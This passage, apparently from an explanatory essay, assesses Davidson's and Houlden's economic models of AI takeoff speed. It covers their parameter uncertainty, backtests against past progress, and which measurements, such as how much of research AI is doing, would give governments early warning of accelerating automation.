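The critic's version of the 2023 code moved some results by years. The reviewer questioned another equation, in which Davidson multiplies compute by software efficiency, so a better algorithm saves the same percentage of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. But in one set of experiments, transformers, the networks behind current language models, had an advantage over an older design that grew with compute. If that pattern held from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, the advantage would grow about 150-fold. Three such advances would together be worth several million times as much as Davidson's equation implies. That would be enough to cross most of the gaps he considered, though it extrapolates a long way from one set of experiments.

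Davidson and Houlden tested two variants themselves. In the first, developers have to retrain their AIs from scratch and use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, which hardly changed the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year stayed a little under 60%, but the chance of at least ten years of progress rose from 17% to 32%, partly because this variant starts earlier, with higher returns and more room to improve.

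Both variants keep the assumption that labour can partly replace compute. With 900 times as much labour, the same chips and the paper's median values, research input rises 30-fold. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, and compute was already scarce, research input would not rise at all. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily one replaces the other support opposite conclusions. The more modest result holds in the variants that Davidson and Houlden tried, but it might not hold if the equation combining labour and compute were changed.

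### Parameters that nobody can separate

Nobody has yet observed either end of the gap in the 2023 model. Developers may learn the compute requirement for 20% automation when AI reaches that level, but even then it will be hard to measure what share of the world's cognitive work AI could do. Davidson's simulations allowed some inputs to vary together. For example, high requirements for full automation tended to go with wide gaps. But his broader lesson about slow takeoffs comes from varying only the gap.

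In the 2025 model, past growth can be used to estimate r but not p, and the pace of progress depends on both. With r at 1.2, the second doubling takes 98% as long as the first if p is 0.15, and 93% if p is 0.6. Davidson and Houlden sampled r and p independently because their best evidence was about r. This fairly represents what they know, but more data of the same kind would not settle how quickly progress accelerates. A laboratory could learn more about p by giving some teams twice as many AI agents as others, with the same chips, and comparing how much faster they improve their software.

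### Testing the models on the past

The reviewer suggested starting Davidson's model in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress. The test would be imperfect, since Davidson probably chose some parameters with those years in mind, and AI did very little research at the time, but a large error would still be informative. The reviewer also asked for the earliest surprising prediction that anyone could check, perhaps one for around 2027.

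Two of the model's assumptions already look outdated. In his 2023 report, Davidson assumed that algorithms for training advanced AI would double in efficiency every two and a half years, which he called conservative. In 2025, he and Houlden assumed that training efficiency would double every six months. Davidson had warned in 2023 that a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years closer and shorten takeoff. He also assumed that investors would wake up to AI's potential in about 2034, but a rush of money into AI within months of the report's publication made that date look late.

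The main version of the 2025 model can't be tested this way until AI has automated research, but the gradual variant can. With an eventual speed-up of 8, the variant implies that software progress should be about 2.5 times as fast after one year. METR's study of Anthropic suggests roughly 2.4 times, on the assumptions described earlier. The match is encouraging, but METR's range is also consistent with eventual speed-ups from about 3 to 17, and the study covered only one company.

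### What a model can do when it fails

Neither model does well enough on all five questions for its forecast dates to be reliable. Both can still be useful for other purposes.

Writing a forecast as code exposes its assumptions. Because Davidson's code was public, the critic found that it tied the difficulty of easy tasks to that of hard ones, and could then measure how much this link mattered. Nobody could have discovered the link if Davidson had only said that takeoff would last about three years.

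A model can also identify a threshold without predicting whether AI will cross it. To get three years of AI progress in one year from software alone, software progress has to average six times its recent pace. This follows from assuming that software and compute have contributed equally, and it doesn't depend on r or on the distance to any limit. A speed-up of 2.4 is well short of the threshold. A company that measured a lasting speed-up of 6 would know it had crossed the threshold, even if it thought the rest of the model was wrong.

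Finally, a model can show what is worth measuring. Davidson varied each input in turn and found that the length of takeoff depended most on the compute needed for full automation, followed by the gap. (The reviewer warned that this method can mislead when the effect of one input depends on the others, and suggested averaging over many settings of the rest.) The simulations in Open Philanthropy's report also indicate how much warning different measurements would give:

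| Time before full automation | Median doubling time of software efficiency | Median doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

The model probably overstates how fast output grows, because it assumes that firms adopt AI without delay. Software efficiency would give little early warning, because its doubling time barely changes between ten and five years before full automation, and most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. If the model is even roughly right about this, governments would do better to measure directly how much of the research AI is doing, and how much that speeds up the work, than to wait for a clear change in the rate of software progress.
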